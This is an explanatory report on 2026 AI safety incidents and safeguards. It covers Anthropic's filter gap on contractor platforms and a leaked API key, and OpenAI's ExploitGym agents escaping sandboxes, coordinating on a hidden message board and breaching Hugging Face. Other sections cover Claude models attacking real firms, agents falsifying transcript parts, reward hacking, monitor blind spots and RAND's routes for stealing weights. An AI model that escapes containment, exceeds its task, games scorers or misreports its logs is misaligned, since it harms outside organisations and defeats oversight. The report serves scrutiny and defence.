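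The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. The missing record explains much of why the gap lasted so long. Someone reading such a record could have asked why so many requests that the filters would have blocked were getting answers.

An empty log can mean that a filter found nothing or that it was off. With this much traffic, though, an empty log should have looked odd. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's best filter design, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, most of them probably false alarms. A company can also check that a filter is on by regularly sending each platform a test request that should be blocked.

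Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, Anthropic concedes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to refer to the first of Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, which covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to make a known weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

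Anthropic itself vetted customers who wanted exemptions from the same filters, so it was much stricter with them than with the roughly 50,000 contractors who were in effect exempt.

### What the review can establish

Without a log, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the affected period for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful work.

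This is good evidence that contractors didn't openly misuse the platforms on any significant scale. Suppose Sonnet 5 caught only half of the dangerous transcripts. If there had been five, the chance that it missed them all would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If there had been only one, the chance would be 50%, so the review is much less informative about a single bad actor. Even the 3% assumes that the misses are independent, but someone who disguised a request well enough to fool the classifier once could probably do it again.

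According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 reviewed what the contractors typed. A search of those messages alone could miss the kinds of attacks that had led Anthropic to adopt its exchange classifier, which also reads the model's answers.

Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, though reading all of them would not have taken long. If 35 of the 378 had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 35 about one time in twenty. Red teamers are supposed to write dangerous-looking requests, so it's reasonable to expect most of these transcripts to be innocent. But Anthropic had named a red-teaming role as one way a threat actor could get access, and that person's requests would have been among these transcripts.

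Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, links this to Anthropic's assumption that a weapons project needs repeated help over weeks. That is plausible, but a contractor could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself defends keeping customers' data for 30 days on the grounds that misuse can be spread over many requests. It has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Searching for contractors who kept returning to one dangerous subject would therefore provide better evidence than the length of their conversations.

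### The API key

In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos Preview was reachable through it with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The response was fast, but it is little evidence that Anthropic could detect such access itself, since the access had gone on for weeks and the warning came from outside.

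The contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or breach Anthropic's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, their access ran through the vendor's environment, not the system that serves customers. Anthropic could therefore end their access by closing that route, which would not have been enough if they had copied the weights.

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and notes that the company reviewed the logs. He worries more about distillation. But distillation needs a large volume of answers, and the number a few contractors could collect might not have been much use.

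### Correcting February

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filter gap was still open. The *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that the company's models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time filters and manual vetting of users with exemptions among the protections for the stronger models. In August, Anthropic conceded that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has since raised its rating of the February risk to low.

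The change from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret because neither label corresponds to a number. It is more useful to know that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as the company admits. This seems right, because taking eleven months to find one gap is evidence that the company may also have missed gaps in systems it hasn't checked yet.

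Other failures in the August report support the inference. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. In another failure, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings for several model generations, and nobody noticed.

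Anthropic's routine checks found few of these problems. It learned of the agents from the deleted jobs and of the API key from an outside tip. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic discovered its models' unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. If someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak.

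### What safety training still did

While the filters were off, the contractors still faced whatever safety training the models had. That training probably hindered plainly worded requests, since Mythos 5 handled nearly all of them harmlessly without filters. It probably did much less against jailbreaks, many of which worked on an unfiltered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Those results come from other models and settings, so they give only a rough idea of what happened on the platforms. The contractors may also have been talking to unfinished models. Companies collect ratings to train a model further, and a snapshot from early in post-training may refuse much less than the released version. If some contractors worked with helpful-only snapshots, those models would have refused almost nothing.

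Without the biological filters, contractors used Anthropic's stronger models with roughly the protection that the company considered adequate for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model. In February, Anthropic sold Sonnet 4 under a lower set of protections that included safety training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities but not the filters. It required filters for Claude Opus 4.6 and other stronger models because it didn't think those measures were enough for them. Safety training probably stopped a curious contractor from getting weapons advice by simply asking, but it would have been a much weaker barrier to a professional red teamer, whose job is to get past refusals.

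### What outsiders learn about internal models

The public knows about this because Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports. It introduced them in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). It expects to publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally.

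The February report includes alignment assessments of two variants that ordinary customers can't use: a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a government version of Sonnet 4.5. The August report covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Model 2 is somewhat more capable. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 and has not run its full set of pre-launch tests on the model. It did review the model more briefly before wide internal use, and first deployed it where controls were better.

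The August report also gives figures on internal monitoring, which companies rarely publish. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by agents in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Further filtering leaves about 50 cases a week for staff to read. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

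Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring so that future models wouldn't learn about them from training data. It also lists ten controls that protect its weights, but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The reasons for secrecy are defensible, but readers can't judge how much protection the controls provide. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

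Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check the draft section on misalignment for misrepresentations and omissions, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was largely faithful, but that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, but this one had access to far more of the record than most auditors get.

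The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a risk report since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The review did not cover the section on biological weapons, where the contractor gap appears.

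Anthropic has also started to publish some findings between risk reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. Anthropic (2026)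 calls its version the Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

These developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. The law requires a public report on a model only when a developer deploys it, so a company can use a model like Model 2 internally without publishing one. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and the contractors' work probably falls under that exception.

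The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither of the contractor failures appears to fit any of these, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report them as incidents. SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This would presumably cover the February rating if Anthropic didn't know about the gap.

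The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and Anthropic signed. Signatories agree to protect weights against insiders as well as outside attackers, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. Unlike SB 53, the code requires this report whether or not anyone gets hurt.

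Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they put on the market. The report must describe the versions they sell or use and how the safeguards differ between them, so it would cover many of the unrestricted variants that companies keep. The public gets at most a summary. The rules may not cover a model that never reaches the market, because a recital of the AI Act suggests that they exclude purely internal uses that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that helps write the code behind a public product may not qualify for that exclusion.

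Neither set of rules guaranteed that the public would hear about the contractor platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap under its own policy, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault. When the report came out, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

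## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: internal models tested with safeguards off

Anthropic's contractors used models without biological filters because of a mistaken setting, but OpenAI left its filters off on purpose in July 2026 to measure how well two of its models could hack. The models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

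### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to exploit one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the models as agents, some for days at a time. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Others ran on a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

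By 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board inside OpenAI's research systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later studied the board. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

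Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials for other systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

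Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, which by then were also breaking into its own research systems. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

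OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents had read 956 secrets in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The article also describes warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. In late May, a team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to agents doing similar things during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided to let the run continue.

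By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model, which carried out most of the attack but never went on sale.

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI's public products have several safeguards that the agents in this test didn't have.

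| Safeguard | What it does in OpenAI's products | Why the test lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters | Block dangerous hacking requests and answers | OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do |
| Production system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) | Encourage the model to stay within bounds | OpenAI tests research models with lighter, generic prompts |
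| Auto-review | Has a second model check risky actions before the agent takes them | OpenAI hadn't extended it to this kind of test |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Has another model read the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour | OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's coding agents and many of its training runs |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was about hacking. That is a good reason to turn off the filters, which would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe and spoiled the test, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the agent's score, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities with the monitor on.

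### Hindsight tests

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production harness and system prompt. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented most of the bad behaviour with better instructions, without filters.

The figure needs some caution because OpenAI's technical report names two different set-ups. One passage, which calls the experiments preliminary, names that of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, while another names ChatGPT's. The word "can" also suggests a best result rather than an average. OpenAI may not have tested the research model, since it had stopped running that model by 25 July and told the outside reviewers that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

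Even a real hundredfold drop might not be enough at this scale. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and one in a hundred, or 200 in all, would try to break out. A hundredfold drop would leave two on average, and if the agents act independently, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one tries. Two agents would probably do less damage than 200, though, because the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents sharing what they found.

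OpenAI also reports that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That warning would have been valuable, since the agents needed only 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different incident.

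An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the agents carry on. A monitor for a hacking test would probably raise many false alarms, because the test is designed to elicit suspicious behaviour. Staff who see dozens of false alarms a day may well ignore a real alert.

Anthropic ran similar retrospective tests on the three break-ins by Claude models that it had disclosed in July, and found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious one, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. OpenAI's agents usually stated openly what they were doing, which made them easier to catch.

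Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they studied, so that those parts misstated a command or its result. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the reviewers received, or if OpenAI overlooked these cases.

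### What the models had learned

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that reviewers concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had a way to produce those answers within hours of finding each other. They had read about ExploitGym online and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

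Agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning, which OpenAI showed to the reviewers, contradicts a Fortune (2026) article that had claimed in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The article also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The reviewers found none that tried to alert a human.

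OpenAI traces much of this to training. The research model learned partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score on a task. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Agents had also begun to share information through channels they weren't supposed to use, and the more serious cases had increased sharply.

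OpenAI had also trained the model not to give up, which is useful on hard tasks but harmful on impossible ones. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer can buy.

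These findings make training a likely cause, but they don't prove it, because many things change during a training run. According to The Decoder, METR recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic did roughly the reverse by training a model further on 80 real training tasks that its models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the new model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic reports that the original model and several of its public models didn't misbehave as much. This is better evidence of cause, since the extra training was the main difference between the two versions. However, Anthropic had picked tasks that reward cheating, so the experiment can't show how much harm a few such tasks would do in an ordinary training run.

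### The limits of the outside review

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they spent nearly all their time on the period from 7 to 13 July. They couldn't run the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

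The three reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The reviewers caught several errors by these agents and expect there are more. They also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so their report may be too favorable to those agents.

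The main facts are probably accurate, since the reviewers could check the board's messages against the transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The review therefore provides no independent check on OpenAI's findings about the hundredfold drop and the day's warning.

### Would a safety-trained model have done the same?

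OpenAI's first statement mentioned "reduced cyber refusals", which could mean that the company had altered the weights. But Wijk and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol as the publicly deployed model with its cybersecurity filters off. It was not a helpful-only model, and as far as they could tell, the research model wasn't either.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. One of them repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. Sol's safety training didn't stop it from joining in. But agents running on the research model had already set up the board and started the attack, and Sol might not have done either by itself. The 5% doesn't measure how likely Sol was to join, because it also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched.

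Anthropic's incidents are a better test because no other agents were involved. Anthropic reported the first three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it was online by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that Python programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into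 outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

Anthropic first regarded these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

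Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The three models faced the same situation, so the difference presumably comes from their training. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so they could do so less often against real targets.

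The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had no sandbox to escape from. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters off, took two. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but it was also lucky that none of the attacks worked.

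So a safety-trained model with its filters off can attack outsiders without encouragement from other agents. But none of the Claude incidents involved agents working together, and there is no evidence that Sol or Claude would have organised an attack by hundreds of agents. That coordination probably had more to do with the message board and the research model's training in teamwork.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent incidents like this one, because the testers' requests were legitimate. They had asked the models to attack practice targets, and the models caused harm by going beyond those requests. A model that is good at refusing criminals can still exceed a legitimate request.

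### The evaluation dilemma

A company can't solve the problem by testing with its filters on, because filters hide a model's abilities just as refusals do. In one browser-hacking test, Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every attempt, so the model's score was almost no guide to what a jailbroken or stolen copy could do.

Testing with the filters off gives a more accurate score, but the company is then running the dangerous system itself. The conditions may also be worse than any customer would create, with thousands of copies, huge budgets and some impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way. The model is also often new, so nobody yet knows how it behaves.

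Many safeguards don't lower the score, so the dilemma is easier to manage than it looks. At the end of August, Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that each sandbox is sealed and each task can be solved, and to run a live monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the agreed scope. It also wants boundaries written as instructions. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds itself online, it may doubt that anything else is real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still be clear.

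Some of these measures have drawbacks. The hardest tasks show the limits of a model's ability, and a tester can't always tell an impossible task from one that no model has solved yet. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack. A monitor that ends a run by mistake lowers the score.

Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the next models will be better at finding holes in them. She is probably right about software sandboxes, and her argument is a good reason to train models not to try to escape. But a company testing a new model doesn't yet know whether that training worked, so it still needs the sandbox. The company could at least check how the model behaves on harmless tasks that are impossible to complete before giving it a hacking test without filters.

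Outside testers face the same dilemma, and they may get fewer chances to test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK institute didn't receive the model before its September launch, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Fewer outside tests mean fewer accidents in other people's test environments, but also fewer independent checks of companies' claims.

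### OpenAI's response

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its next generation of models, the Astra class, it requires monitoring for all tool use. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The requirement to pause addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

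OpenAI is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and changing its training. The new training is meant to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes have caused delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also delayed the release of Astra.

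OpenAI responded by restricting access to the research model's weights. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and two days later it stopped training and running the model and everything derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began to replace the encryption keys. Even with the whole company involved in the emergency, OpenAI had trouble keeping track of every copy, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

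## Theft of model weights: what a thief obtains

OpenAI could shut down its research model because the copies were on computers it controlled. If someone steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the company can't shut that copy down. Its filters, monitoring and account checks run on its own servers, so the thief doesn't have to defeat any of them. Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a bypass, but it couldn't add one to a stolen copy.

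*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of the problem, by the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model of the time, so a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost under $5. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. Companies find it harder to protect than the weights, because more staff have to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief may also be able to infer it from the weights.

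Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how. Stolen know-how can improve several generations of models, but only if the thief has the engineers and computers to apply it.

A stolen model goes out of date. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are free to download. The thief's advantage over someone who waits for a comparable free model may therefore last about a year, which is still long enough to do a lot of damage.

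### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations, usually to steal other things.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the company hasn't updated |
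| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the product that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another copy of the weights with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
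| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Strong protection against one category of attack does little to stop the others. Suppose an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the company closes one route completely, the chance falls only to about 17%.

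RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably stop the matching class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a record of who opens sensitive files |
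| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
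| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers; eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data in SL4 relies on the size of a leading model's weights, which run to terabytes. Copying a two-terabyte model through hardware that lets out one megabyte per second would take 23 days. The same connection could carry around 250,000 tokens of text per second, so in principle customers would hardly notice the limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

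The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

### Where companies stand

No leading company publishes enough detail for outsiders to assign it a level. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have had some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants to make SL5 possible for American companies within three years. A more recent essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies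 at roughly SL3. If both estimates are right, the companies have made some progress, but a capable state could still steal their weights.

The companies' own statements are consistent with this. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that theft would be difficult for most attackers, but it excluded state-backed groups and sophisticated insiders. The claim therefore amounts to roughly SL3 without part of the insider threat. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, acknowledges that well-resourced states are among those who want the weights, and calls on developers to protect the weights from both insiders and outsiders.

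Plans for stronger protection have been vague. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described a future standard that would protect weights from states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of the companies' plans, calls this standard not really credible without more detail. It also notes that Google DeepMind planned only up to SL4, and only for AI far more capable than the models of the time. The think tank IFP wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which would at least give the companies a common target.

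In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as specifying that the security work concerns the model's weights, and that the company wanted a higher standard "than we had at that time". Anthropic had therefore judged its existing protection inadequate for the next model, although it didn't say what level it was aiming for.

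### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

A year earlier, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, had accused the company of breaking its own policy. In that policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, explicitly including corporate espionage teams. But Claude runs in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

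Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later pointed to a May 2025 update that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise. His colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed that the scenario was out of scope, and doubted that the cloud companies had executives who would approve stealing from partners, or teams to do it.

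The argument then moved to who counts as an insider. The policy's definition of a sophisticated insider covered anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or with the right to request temporary access. Habryka thought most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had such access, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves.

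That answer weakened Anthropic's defence, because on Karnofsky's reading a cloud employee who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's policy did promise protection against that person. He guessed, without confidence, that such an employee would find it quite hard to get the weights out, and he said he would push for a clearer policy.

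Habryka seems to be right about the wording. There is much less evidence about the danger itself, because Anthropic wouldn't discuss its arrangements with particular partners. Habryka estimated a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Habryka was also unsure whether better security would be good for the world. A company that expects rivals to steal its model may hesitate to spend $100 billion on training it, and outsiders could examine stolen weights for dangers the company had kept quiet about. But these benefits depend on who the thief is, because a criminal group that steals a model capable of writing exploits is unlikely to audit it.

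### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. In both cases the company had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers.

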